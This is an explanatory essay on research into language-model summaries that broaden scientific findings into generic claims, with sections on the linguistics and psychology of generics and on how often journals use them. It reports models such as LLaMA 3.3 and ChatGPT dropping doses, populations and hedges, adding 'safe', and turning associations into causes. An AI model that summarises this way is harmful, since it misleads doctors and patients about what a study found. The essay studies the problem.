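# Do language models convert quantified scientific findings into unwarranted generic claims?

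## What happens when a quantified finding becomes a generic claim?

A generic is a statement about a whole kind of thing, with no word such as "all" or "most" for how many members it covers. "Tigers are striped" and "statins reduce cardiovascular events" are both generics. Scientific findings are usually narrower. For example, a certain number of people took a certain dose for a certain time, and some share of them improved. Doctors, students and journalists increasingly ask large language models to summarise such findings, and the summaries sometimes replace the narrower result with a generic.

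*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the drug dulaglutide. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the trial's abstract and described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes. The abstract's conclusion was narrower.

| | Conclusion of the abstract | Sentence from the model |
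|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, once a week | none |
| Comparison | placebo | none |
| Duration | 26 weeks | none |
| Patients | youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Benefit | better blood-sugar control, no effect on body-mass index (BMI) | better blood-sugar control |
| Safety | no mention | "safe" |
| Verb | "was superior" | "is" |

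The model kept the disease, the age group and the outcome. It dropped the dose, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period, the patients' other treatments, the finding of no effect on BMI, and the past tense. It added a word about safety that is not in the conclusion.

The rest of the abstract of *Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (2022) gives the numbers behind these limits. The investigators randomly assigned 154 participants, aged 10 to under 18, to placebo or one of the two doses. Over 26 weeks, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, rose by 0.6 percentage points on placebo but fell by 0.6 points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher. About half of the lower dose's advantage therefore came from the placebo group getting worse, which readers can see only if a summary keeps the comparison. In the two drug groups together, 51%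 of participants ended with a glycated haemoglobin level below 7.0%, against 14% on placebo. Stomach and bowel side effects were more common on the drug, though the investigators found its safety profile consistent with that in adults.

"Effective" fits all of this, but it would fit equally well if 30% or 90% had got below 7.0%, so readers can't recover the number from the word. Still, the investigators' own conclusion is a little broader than their trial, because they recruited only participants above the 85th percentile for BMI and their final sentence leaves that out.

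### Generics and the silent operator

Generics take several forms in English. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list the bare plural ("potatoes contain vitamin C"), the indefinite singular ("a potato contains vitamin C"), the definite singular ("the potato contains vitamin C") and the mass noun, which takes no article and no plural. Names of drugs and treatments mostly behave like mass nouns, so "dulaglutide is effective" is a generic even though it contains no plural. In *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) collected over three million generics from websites and academic papers, and they report that the bare plural is the most common form. Their examples from academic papers include "car seats save lives".

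Sentences that aren't generic can also take any of these forms. "Tigers are on the front lawn" has the same grammar as "tigers are striped", but it is about particular tigers. One test, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, is to replace the subject with a broader noun and check whether the new sentence follows. "Tigers are on the front lawn" implies that animals are on the front lawn, but "tigers are striped" doesn't imply that animals are striped. Because the grammar is shared, generics are hard to find by grammar alone. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues started with 14.3 million bare-plural sentences and had 3.2 million left after a trained classifier screened out noisy text and sentences about particular things.

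Researchers studying scientific prose usually include tense in their definition of a generic. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, treat generics as present-tense generalizations without a quantifier such as "some" or "many". By that definition, "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" is a generic, but adding "some" before "people" would make it non-generic.

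It is tempting to take a generic as shorthand for a sentence with a quantifier that the writer left out. The trouble is that no quantifier fits:

- "All" is too strong. "Ravens are black" stays true although albino ravens exist.
- "Most" fails in both directions. Over 80% of books are paperbacks, yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false. Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, yet "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true.
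- "Some" would rescue the mosquitoes, but it would also make "books are paperbacks" true, along with "ducks are female".

Adverbs like "usually" don't capture the meaning of a generic either, since "books are usually paperbacks" is true and "books are paperbacks" is not. People don't accept generics by counting how many cases fit. Turning a quantified scientific result into a generic therefore matters, because a generic doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage.

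Most linguists deal with the puzzle by positing an operator, Gen, that speakers never pronounce. On this view "ravens are black" has three parts:

`Gen x [raven(x)] [black(x)]`

The first bracket, the restrictor, picks out the things under discussion (ravens). The second, the matrix, gives the property (being black). Gen relates the two brackets and occupies a position that "always" or "usually" could also fill. With "always", the sentence is true if every raven is black. With Gen, it means roughly "if something is a raven then, typically, it is black", and linguists have argued since the 1970s about what "typically" means.

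A minority of theorists reject the operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Liebesman, who holds that "tigers have stripes" simply ascribes stripes to the kind, much as "dinosaurs are extinct" ascribes extinction to dinosaurs. The standard reply is that this view has difficulty with "cats lick themselves", which would then mean "cats lick cats". Whoever is right, the three-part form is useful for analyzing summaries because it gives each limit of a finding a place. In the dulaglutide trial, the dose, the 26 weeks and the patients belong in the restrictor, and "better than placebo" belongs in the matrix. The model's sentence has fewer limits in its restrictor and a stronger claim in its matrix.

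### Five changes that are easy to confuse

A quantified finding becomes a generic claim when it loses its quantifier. If "51% of treated participants got below 7.0%" became "dulaglutide brings glycated haemoglobin below 7.0%", the drug and the outcome would stay the same, but the share of participants who reached that level would be missing. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this kind of change was the most frequent form of broadening in their sample.

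Changing a claim from past to present tense can broaden it even if the original had no quantifier. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In the summary from ChatGPT-3.5, coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about coffee in general. Summaries often drop a quantifier and change the tense together, and the two changes are hard to count separately because the usual definition of a generic includes the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee classify one example as a shift to generics in which bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer in the abstract and "is associated" with it in the summary, though both specify adults with obesity.

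A summary can also drop the population or the conditions, which removes part of the restrictor. One abstract reported that, among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a claim that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing such clots after a hip or knee replacement, leaving out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) calls the same kind of loss "scope expansion" in AI-written research reports, where a result from one set-up or experimental condition becomes a general conclusion. A summary can lose these details even without using a generic. For example, "In the trial, 51% of patients got below 7.0%" includes a percentage and uses the past tense, but omits the dose,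 age and duration.

Dropping a hedge makes a claim sound more certain but doesn't change its scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast evidence suggesting that X "may cause" Y with the conclusion that X "causes" Y. In one of their real examples, a radiologist offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and the model Qwen3 8B presented it as the explanation when paraphrasing the report. A claim can also become broader while sounding less certain. The enoxaparin summary opens with "the study suggests", a hedge that the quoted result lacked, but makes a wider claim than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee often saw hedges on broadened claims, so cautious wording doesn't guarantee a narrow claim.

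The last of the five turns a description into a recommendation. Researchers reported that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". The chatbot DeepSeek rendered this as "a safe and effective treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee class the new wording as guidance for action, reasoning that the researchers may have given no advice because they lacked the evidence for it. The dulaglutide sentence has almost the same wording and also leans toward a recommendation.

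Studies differ in which of these they count. Peters and Chin-Yee classify a text's conclusion as generalized if the text contains a generic, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation, and as restricted otherwise. They don't count lost conditions or lost hedges by themselves. A summary that reported the dulaglutide result in the past tense but left out the dose and the 26 weeks would still be classified as restricted, while one that only changed "was" to "is" would be classified as generalized. The measure is consistent, but it doesn't capture everything a careful reader would call broadening.

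Turning an association into a cause is a separate problem from overgeneralizing. Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favourable lifestyle factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee correctly list this as a change of tense, but the change from an association to a cause is more serious, and it could happen without any widening of scope ("in these women, each factor lowered the risk"). Conversely, "bariatric surgery is associated with less cancer" is a generic with no causal claim. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) treats causality, certainty and generality as separate dimensions for this reason, and includes sensational language as a fourth.

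### How a language model produces a summary

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the user's request, the source text and what it has generated so far, and then selects one. The probabilities come from patterns in its training text, which includes many scientific papers and news stories, along with the generic claims they contain. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether the finished sentence covers the same patients as the source.

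Temperature controls how the model selects each piece of text. At zero, it takes the most probable piece practically every time, and at higher settings it chooses less probable ones more often. Programmers can set the temperature, but people who use a chatbot's website generally cannot. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT's default is widely assumed to be 0.7, though OpenAI, its developer, has not disclosed it.

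After initial training, developers usually add preference training, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or automated raters prefer. If raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, the model will produce more of them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this is one reason models broaden findings, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

### Broadening and lack of warrant

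A summary broadens a finding when its claim is wider than the one in its source. A claim is unwarranted when it is wider than the available evidence supports, so a broadened claim can still be warranted. Readers can detect broadening by comparing the summary with its source, but they need knowledge of the field to judge whether the claim is warranted.

In the dulaglutide case it largely is. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked for a study of the two weekly doses in patients aged 10 to 17. The FDA's *Division Summary Memo/CDTL Review* sets out the basis for extending the drug's approval from adults to patients aged 10 and older. On the March 2026 US label, the FDA treats the drug's safety and effectiveness, alongside diet and exercise, as established for that age group but not for younger children. The supporting study is the same 26-week trial with 154 participants.

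The regulator, which had far more than an abstract to go on, also went from "was superior to placebo" to a general statement about the drug. The model's sentence is too broad if "youths" includes children under 10, and it should mention the side effects alongside "safe". Most of the rest is defensible. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that generics of this kind could lead practitioners to use unsafe treatments. That may well be true of other summaries, but their example only weakly supports it.

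The broader version is still a poor summary, because someone who asks what an abstract found wants to know what its authors were prepared to conclude, and the model did not have a regulator's file to draw on when it generated that version. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise argue that when a user asks only for a summary, any departure from the source's scope is a fault in the output. They compared summaries with the original texts and did not assess whether the claims in those texts were warranted.

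A summary can mislead without broadening its source. If researchers overstate a result from a small, unrepresentative sample, a faithful summary repeats the overstatement, and comparing the summary with its source won't reveal the problem. A model can also narrow a claim, turning a well-supported generic into a past-tense report about one sample. The share of summaries that mislead could therefore be lower or higher than the share that broaden their sources.

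## How much evidence do people need to accept a generic, and what do they infer from it?

Many people accept a generic when well under half of a kind has the property, but when they hear the same generic without being told how many members have the property, they assume that nearly all do. The psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman reported this gap in 2010, using invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

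Participants in the original experiment were randomly assigned to one of two tasks. One group read a generic such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated the percentage of lorches with purple feathers. The other group read a percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the generic was true or false. In *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), who repeated the experiment, report that the original averages were about 95% for the estimates and 70% for the truth judgments.

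The researchers got the 70% figure by averaging all the percentages at which a participant answered "true", so it is not the point where people start to accept a generic. Someone who said "true" at 50%, 70% and 90% would score 70%, and someone who said "true" every time would score 50%. An average of 70% therefore fits a group in which many people wanted about half the kind to have the property, while others accepted 10% or 30%. The common summary that people accept generics at 10% is true of some people but probably not of the typical participant.

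The scoring doesn't explain the gap. Someone who took the generic to mean "at least half" would score 70 on the truth task and, told only the generic, might guess 75, halfway between 50 and 100. The actual estimates were about 95. Cimpian and his colleagues also tested sentences with "most", and for those the two averages matched.

Cella and colleagues found the gap again among 112 American adults, and it was large, at about two standard deviations. They then tested invented groups of people, which matters here because many scientific findings are about people. Participants who had heard no generic expected people to vary more than animals do, but after hearing one, participants gave estimates about as high for people as for animals. The gap is known to shrink for properties that sound accidental or temporary, such as muddy feathers or broken legs.

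### How a true-sounding sentence misleads

Suppose a drug stops migraine attacks in 30% of patients. A writer who thinks 30% is enough to justify a generic reports that "the drug stops migraine attacks". A reader who knows nothing else about the drug takes this to mean that it works for nearly all patients. The writer believes the sentence, and the reader interprets it as people usually do, but the reader's estimate is about three times too high.

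To find out whether a generic about a drug is misleading, a reader has to ask how many patients the drug helped. The writer will say the generic is true, and a patient whom the drug didn't help won't disprove it, because generics tolerate exceptions. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give the real example "parrots carry psittacosis", which would lead most listeners to assume that the disease is widespread among parrots.

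However, the migraine story combines two separate results. Different people did the two tasks, and nobody passed a sentence to anyone else. The estimates of 95% also came from people who knew nothing else about lorches. Most adults know that medicines don't work for everyone, so they would probably guess lower for a medicine.

### Why people accept rare properties and reject common ones

Theorists disagree about whether the meaning of a generic includes what proportion of a kind has the property. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that it does not. In her 2008 account, generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which people use before they learn to reason with words like "all" and "most". One piece of evidence, which *Do Ducks Lay Eggs* repeats from earlier work, is that people can answer "how many tigers are striped?" with "most tigers are striped" but not with "tigers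 are striped".

Leslie adds that people generalize from very few cases when a property is striking, especially when it is dangerous. Someone who wrongly assumes that all mosquitoes carry a virus wastes a little effort avoiding them, but may die if they wrongly assume that none do. On this view, people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" because the generalization is useful, even if few mosquitoes are infected. Prevalence matters more for properties that are neither striking nor characteristic of the kind.

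If people generalize by default, they should sometimes do so even when a sentence contains a quantifier. Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg tested this in 2011. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people tend to accept "all ducks lay eggs", which is false because male ducks don't. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralization effect. Leslie proposes that judging "all" takes more effort, so people evaluate the generic "ducks lay eggs" instead.

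Another possible explanation is that people were thinking only of the ducks that could lay eggs. *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint* (Ryu, Yang and Park, 2022) describes theories of this kind for the plain generic "ducks lay eggs". If participants did the same with "all ducks", they applied the quantifier to a narrower group rather than ignoring it. Leslie's explanation is more worrying for science writing because it implies that readers can ignore even an explicit quantifier.

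Sandeep Prasada and colleagues (2013) focus on how a property is connected to its kind. In an example from Passanisi and Hampton's *Gender-specific generic sentences*, people agree that an aeroplane has wings because it is an aeroplane, but they wouldn't say that a car has a radio because it is a car. Both generics are acceptable and both properties are common, but only wings have what Prasada calls a principled connection to the kind. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, 2021) gives a watch's telling the time as another example of a principled connection.

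This explains why people reject some generics that prevalence alone would support. Nearly all humans are over three years old, yet "humans are over three years old" sounds wrong, because being over three isn't part of what it is to be human. It may also explain how people understand drug claims. A reader could take "dulaglutide lowers blood sugar" to describe what the drug does by its nature, perhaps with no percentage in mind, and assume that something interfered in patients who don't respond.

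Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, return to prevalence to explain generics. They start from the idea that a quantifier sets a prevalence threshold. "Some dogs have four legs" is true if more than 0% of dogs have four legs, and "Most dogs have four legs" is true if more than 50% do. They argue that a generic also has a threshold, but a vague one that listeners must infer from what they know about the property.

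Their model treats every threshold from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A prevalence of 90% would pass nine tenths of these thresholds and a prevalence of 10% would pass one tenth. Hearing the generic therefore multiplies the listener's earlier belief in each prevalence, *p*, by *p* itself:

`belief after hearing the generic ∝ p × belief before`

Suppose a listener knows of 20 kinds of bird. In 16 of them no members have purple feathers, in one kind half do, and in three kinds all do. Before hearing anything about lorches, the listener expects, on average, 17.5% of them to have purple feathers. After hearing "lorches have purple feathers", the listener weights each kind by the share of its members with purple feathers. The 16 kinds with none get a weight of 0, the half-purple kind gets 0.5, and the three all-purple kinds get 1 each. The new average is 93%, close to what participants guessed.

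A speaker in the model either utters the generic or stays silent, depending on which would bring the listener's belief closer to the truth. Mathematically, this means the speaker favours the generic whenever the true prevalence is higher than the average prevalence the listener expected beforehand. In this example, the speaker would favour the generic at any prevalence above 17.5%, and the listener would infer a prevalence of 93%. The model thus produces both the low threshold for using the generic and the high prevalence inferred from it, using one set of prior beliefs.

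The same rule explains several standard puzzles about generics. Almost no animals carry malaria, so even a tiny share of infected mosquitoes is above average, which makes "mosquitoes carry malaria" worth saying. "Robins are female" tells the listener nothing new, since about half the members of most animal kinds are female, but "robins lay eggs" is informative because in many kinds no member lays eggs.

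The model depends heavily on what listeners believed beforehand. Cella and colleagues' participants had different expectations about animals and people, so according to the model, a generic should have led to different estimates for each, but the estimates were about the same.

### A worked equation

Ryu and colleagues measured how well prevalence and cue validity account for people's judgments of generics. To measure prevalence, they asked, for example, how likely a duck that you happen to meet is to lay eggs. Cue validity is how strongly a property indicates that its bearer belongs to the kind, so they asked how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck. One group of 360 people rated how acceptable the generics were, and another 96 people rated prevalence or cue validity.

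Of the 84 generics, 20 placed one category inside another, as in "dogs are mammals", and acceptance of these mostly followed prevalence. For the other 64, which attribute a feature to a kind, the researchers fitted this equation:

`A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC`

*A* is acceptability, from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). *P* is expected prevalence, from 0 to 100. *C* is cue validity, from −3 ("very unlikely") to +3 ("very likely"), so a *C* of 0 means that people were unsure, not that the property is useless as a cue. When *P* is 10 and *C* is 2.5, *A* is −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 1.24.

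| Expected prevalence (P) | Cue validity (C) | Acceptability (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 90 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 2.44 |

When cue validity is 0, raising prevalence from 10 to 90 adds 3.2 points, and people go from rejecting the generic to accepting it. When cue validity is 2.5, people accept the generic at both prevalence levels, and the same rise adds only 1.2 points because the last term in the equation is negative. People can therefore accept a generic about a rare property if that property strongly indicates the kind.

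Two of the rated sentences show the pattern. Participants gave "mosquitoes carry malaria" and "cars are yellow" almost the same expected prevalence (24 and 23), but the mosquito sentence had higher cue validity (2.26 versus 0.54) and higher acceptability (2.26 versus −0.43).

The four results are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded to two decimal places. At a prevalence of 90 and a cue validity of 2.5, rounding in the last coefficient alone could shift the answer by more than a point. The rows for a prevalence of 10 are also extrapolations, since none of the 64 sentences had an expected prevalence below 21. *P* is the prevalence people expect, which can be far from the true one. People put the chance that a duck lays eggs at 70%, and their 24% for malaria is far above the real figure.

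Abassy and colleagues refitted the equation to the published ratings and got the same coefficients. They report that prevalence and cue validity explain 55% of the variance in people's judgments, which leaves a lot unexplained. For "Canadians are right-handed", for example, the equation gives about 0.95, a mild acceptance, but the actual rating was −0.87. Ryu and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to generalize about human groups, or can easily think of exceptions. Prasada's account offers another reason, that being right-handed isn't characteristic of Canadians. (Abassy and colleagues also found that language models weigh prevalence and cue validity much as people do, though less clearly.)

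### Relative prevalence and danger

"Canadians are right-handed" could also fail because Canadians are no more right-handed than anyone else. This explanation depends on relative prevalence, which is how common a property is in one kind compared with others. Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026), in *Why boys cry and don't cry*, combine this with absolute prevalence, the share of the kind that has the property. In their framework, people act as intuitive statisticians and compare both kinds of evidence with a threshold for truth that varies with context. The framework assumes that generics convey information useful for action, so it can also account for Leslie's point about danger. It doesn't yet include a formula that predicts particular judgments.

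Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, tested absolute prevalence, relative prevalence and danger in a single experiment. Their set-up is unusually close to summarising research, because they told participants that the study was about how people summarise scientific information truthfully and briefly, in words without numbers. On each of 18 trials, participants saw how many members of each of two invented alien groups had some feature, then rated whether a generic about one group was a justifiable conclusion. The final sample was 175 Belgian psychology students.

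Ratings depended mainly on absolute prevalence. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 1.40 when about 75% of the group had the feature, −0.16 at about 50%, and −1.31 at about 25%. Relative prevalence had a much smaller effect. The average was 0.11 when the feature was about 20 percentage points more common than in the other group, and −0.15 when it was about 20 points less common. Absolute prevalence alone explained 66% of the variance, while none of four formulas based on comparison explained more than 7%.

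This seems to count against accounts built on comparison, but the test gave comparison little chance to show an effect. Hermans and colleagues kept the difference between the two groups to about 20 points or less so that every percentage would stay between 0 and 100. The rates of malaria in mosquitoes and in other insects differ by a far larger ratio. The small gap may also explain why, unlike Ryu and colleagues, they found no sign that comparison matters more when prevalence is low. Because the aliens were unfamiliar, participants also had to rely mostly on the numbers and could draw less on the conceptual knowledge that Leslie and Prasada emphasise.

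The ratings at 25% also seem to conflict with the 2010 result, since these participants mostly considered the generic unjustifiable. Reading the 70% average correctly removes part of the conflict. The studies also asked different questions, and someone can think a sentence is true without considering it a justifiable conclusion from the data. Participants who see high and low percentages side by side may also become stricter about the low ones. If the wording of the question matters, a writer who asks "does my evidence justify this?" may write fewer loose generics than one who asks only "is this true?", though none of these studies compared the two questions directly.

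The evidence that danger makes people more willing to accept generics has weakened since 2010. Cimpian and his colleagues found that people accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than generics about neutral ones. Cella and colleagues found no difference in acceptance between dangerous and neutral properties, even when they reused the original animal properties. They point out that the earlier dangerous properties were often distinctive too, or appeared alongside distinctive ones, so danger may not have caused the original effect. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) did find an effect of danger in three preregistered experiments, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated it.

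Hermans and colleagues found an effect of danger only when about half the group had the feature. At that prevalence, dangerous features averaged −0.09 and harmless ones −0.23, a difference of 0.14 on a six-point range. When they left out the 28 participants who had guessed part of the study's purpose, the interaction behind this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Leslie's account suggests that the effect should be largest at low prevalence, where there is most room for it, but they found none at 25%.

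Danger seems to affect what people infer from a generic differently from whether they accept it. Cella and colleagues found that people gave lower estimates of how common a property was when it was dangerous than when it was neutral. Tessler and Goodman's model predicts this, since listeners expect dangerous properties to be rare. Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz had predicted the opposite, that people would overestimate how common a dangerous property is because it is so memorable. If the finding extends to medicine, readers could infer a lower frequency from "the drug causes liver damage" than from "the drug relieves pain", but the experiment used properties like carrying a deadly virus.

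### From invented animals to treatment effects

The gap probably runs in the same direction for treatments, but the figures of 95% and 70% don't carry over. More basically, these figures are prevalences, and a treatment effect usually isn't one. Peters and colleagues found that readers of real scientific conclusions judged generics more generalizable but less credible than past-tense claims.

A trial typically reports a difference between group averages. If average blood sugar falls by 0.9 points more on a drug than on placebo, the drug may have lowered it by 0.9 points in every patient, or by 1.8 points in half of them and not at all in the rest. The average is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it what share of patients benefited. A reader who concludes from "the drug lowers blood sugar" that it works for 95% of patients is assuming a figure that the study may never have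 measured.

Some trials also report the share of patients who reach a target, which is more like the percentages given for lorches. In the dulaglutide trial, 51% reached it on the drug and 14% on placebo. The 51% may include patients who would have reached the target without the drug, so the share who reached it because of the drug could be anywhere from 37% to 51%, setting aside chance differences between the groups. When participants read that 30% of lorches have purple feathers, there is no placebo rate to subtract.

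Accounts based on comparison handle this better. Kochari, van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, propose that a generic is assertable to the degree that the property is more common in the kind than in the alternatives:

`assertability = P(feature | kind) − P(feature | alternatives)`

If treated patients are the kind and the placebo group is the alternative, the formula gives the difference in response rates that a trial reports, here 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37. The formula suits treatment claims, but the participants in Hermans and colleagues' experiment mostly looked at the absolute share. Readers who do the same with a drug will credit it with recoveries that would have happened without it.

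Cue validity also has a medical counterpart, the share of patients with a good outcome who took the drug. With the dulaglutide trial's response rates and groups of equal size, 51 of every 65 patients who reached the target would have been on the drug, or 78%. This share can be very high even when hardly anyone benefits. Suppose a drug cures 5% of patients with a disease from which nobody otherwise recovers. Every cured patient has taken the drug, so cue validity is at its maximum. If the pattern in Ryu and colleagues' data holds here, "the drug cures the disease" should sound acceptable. A speaker in Tessler and Goodman's model would also favour the sentence if listeners expected almost no drug to cure the disease. Kochari and colleagues' formula gives only 0.05, and anyone going by absolute prevalence would reject it.

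Tessler and Goodman came closest to testing such a case. In one experiment, they varied participants' background knowledge and asked them to judge causal generics such as "Herb X makes wugs sleepy". They report that their model's predictions closely matched people's judgments, as they did for generics about animals. This is some reason to think people judge treatment claims similarly, although the outcome in the experiment, whether a wug is sleepy, is still a simple yes or no.

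## How often do scientists report their own results as generics?

Most psychology articles contain at least one generic about their own results. Fewer than half of articles in leading medical journals do, and the share ranges from 12% in one journal to 77% in another. The counts for the two fields used different rules, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. The differences among the medical journals are more reliable because a single review counted them all by the same rules.

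Mcnulty (2019), in *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings*, describes how the psychology count began. After a conference panel, the developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan talked with Susan Gelman, one of the psychologists behind the 2010 experiment with lorches, about colleagues who turn a simple finding into a universal truth. Callanan contrasted reporting how the five-year-olds in one study behaved with stating how five-year-olds behave. She and Gelman then worked with Jasmine DeJesus and Graciela Solis to review 1,149 articles published in 11 psychology journals in 2015 and 2016. They read each article's title, abstract, and highlights or significance statement, a short list or paragraph of main points that many journals now print beside the abstract.

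Their coding scheme recognised three forms of generic:

- A bare generic states the result outright, as in "people with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information". (Dysphoria is persistent low mood.)
- A framed generic puts the study in front, as in "this study suggests that people with dysphoria are less sensitive".
- A hedged generic adds a word such as "may".

All three are still about people with dysphoria in general. A sentence did not receive the label if it used the past tense or a qualifier such as "some people" or "under certain circumstances".

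Of the 1,149 articles, 89% had at least one generic. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) adds the shares of individual sentences. On average, 16% of the sentences that the team could code in an abstract were generic, compared with 40% in highlights. The share for titles was apparently 87%, although the paper labels that number "abstracts". Articles with more participants were no less likely to contain generics. Authors who described their participants' racial background used generics less often, but 73% of the articles didn't mention race or ethnicity.

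### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

A long text has more chances to include a generic than a short one. If each sentence has a chance *q* of being generic, and the sentences are independent, the chance that a text of *n* sentences has at least one is:

`1 − (1 − q)^n`

With *q* at 16%, an abstract with five codable sentences has a 58% chance of containing a generic, and one with ten has an 83% chance. Adding four highlights at 40% each to the five-sentence abstract raises the chance to 95%. We should therefore expect a figure like 89% even if most sentences contain no generics. The true share is lower than the formula gives, because the formula treats sentences as independent, and an author who writes one generic will probably write another.

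All 11 journals in the 2019 count required highlights or a significance statement, which must have raised the figure. DeJesus and other colleagues later extended the count for developmental psychology, including journals without that requirement. They again coded titles, highlights and abstracts, and found at least one generic in 73% of articles. *Developmental Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Child Psychology*, which asked for highlights, tended to have higher rates than *Child Development* and *Developmental Psychology*, which didn't. Some of that difference could arise because highlights give coders more sentences to search.

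Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, searched the full text of 533 prospective studies, which follow participants forward in time, published in four general medical journals between January 2022 and May 2023. They classified every claim about a study's own results as restricted or generalized, the categories that Peters and Chin-Yee later applied to model summaries. A claim about "most people" with a disease counted as generalized but not as generic. They included hedged claims among the generics, such as the claim that "gene therapy for hemophilia A may enable" steady levels of a clotting factor.

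By these rules, 285 articles (53%) had at least one generalized claim and 246 (46%) had at least one generic. The articles with generics had few of them. The reviewers found 464 in total, an average of fewer than two in each of these articles, and a medical article usually runs to several thousand words.

The same team coded 143 summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for practising doctors, and found generics in 48%. Neither the share of texts with a generic nor the number of generics per text differed significantly between the summaries and the original articles. Since the summaries are far shorter, they must contain more generics per word.

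Experimental philosophers run surveys and experiments on how people judge philosophical cases. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* reports that around 70% of about 170 papers in this field contained at least one generic. The figure comes from a study by Lemeire and Uwe Peters, who coded the abstract, results, discussion and conclusion of 171 articles from eight philosophy journals and treated hedged claims as restricted. The 70% is an upper limit, since it is the share of articles (119) with any unrestricted claim, including non-generic claims about "most philosophers". The true share is probably close to 70%, because 612 of the 646 unrestricted claims were generics.

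| Field | Text searched | Hedged generics | Articles with at least one generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015–16 | title, highlights, abstract | counted | 89% |
| Medicine, 2022–23 | whole article | counted | 46% |
| Experimental philosophy, 2017–23 | abstract, results, discussion, conclusion | not counted | at most 70% |

Despite these differences, medicine can be compared with psychology. The medical reviewers searched much more text than the psychologists and still found generics in a smaller share of articles. Authors in top medical journals therefore seem to use fewer generics, and as Peters and colleagues point out in the medical review, the true difference is probably larger than the reported gap between 89% in psychology and 46% in medicine. In philosophy, searching more text raised the figure and leaving out hedged claims lowered it, so these numbers don't show whether philosophers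 generalize more or less than psychologists.

Labels have also changed between studies. The 2019 team called sentences with "may" hedged generics, but Peters and colleagues, in their 2026 work on how readers interpret generics, put them in a separate category of hedged claims. Recounting the same articles under the 2026 labels could therefore produce a lower number of generics.

Careless coding probably doesn't explain the differences. In the medical review, two coders who knew nothing about the project reclassified a quarter of the material and agreed closely with the original team (a kappa of 0.88 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement in the philosophy count was somewhat lower but still substantial.

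### Journal conventions

The four medical journals differ more from one another than medicine does from psychology.

| Journal | Articles | With a generalized claim | With a generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 141 | 84% | 77% |
| *BMJ* | 54 | 76% | 69% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 228 | 46% | 39% |
| *JAMA* | 110 | 19% | 12% |

Editors' instructions may be one reason. *JAMA* tells authors to give only conclusions that their results directly support and to avoid overgeneralization. The American Medical Association, which publishes *JAMA*, also says in its style guide that conclusions should be "limited to the specific population represented by the study sample". *The Lancet* asks authors for "a general interpretation of the results", and Peters and colleagues found no specific warning there against overgeneralizing. They suggest that this request may unintentionally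 encourage broader claims.

None of the instructions they quote mentions tense, but four fifths of the *JAMA* articles and just over half of those in *NEJM* made only restricted claims, which are simplest to write in the past tense. The dulaglutide trial in *NEJM*, for example, concluded that the drug "was superior" to placebo. In two other leading medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*, most articles used at least one generic in the present tense.

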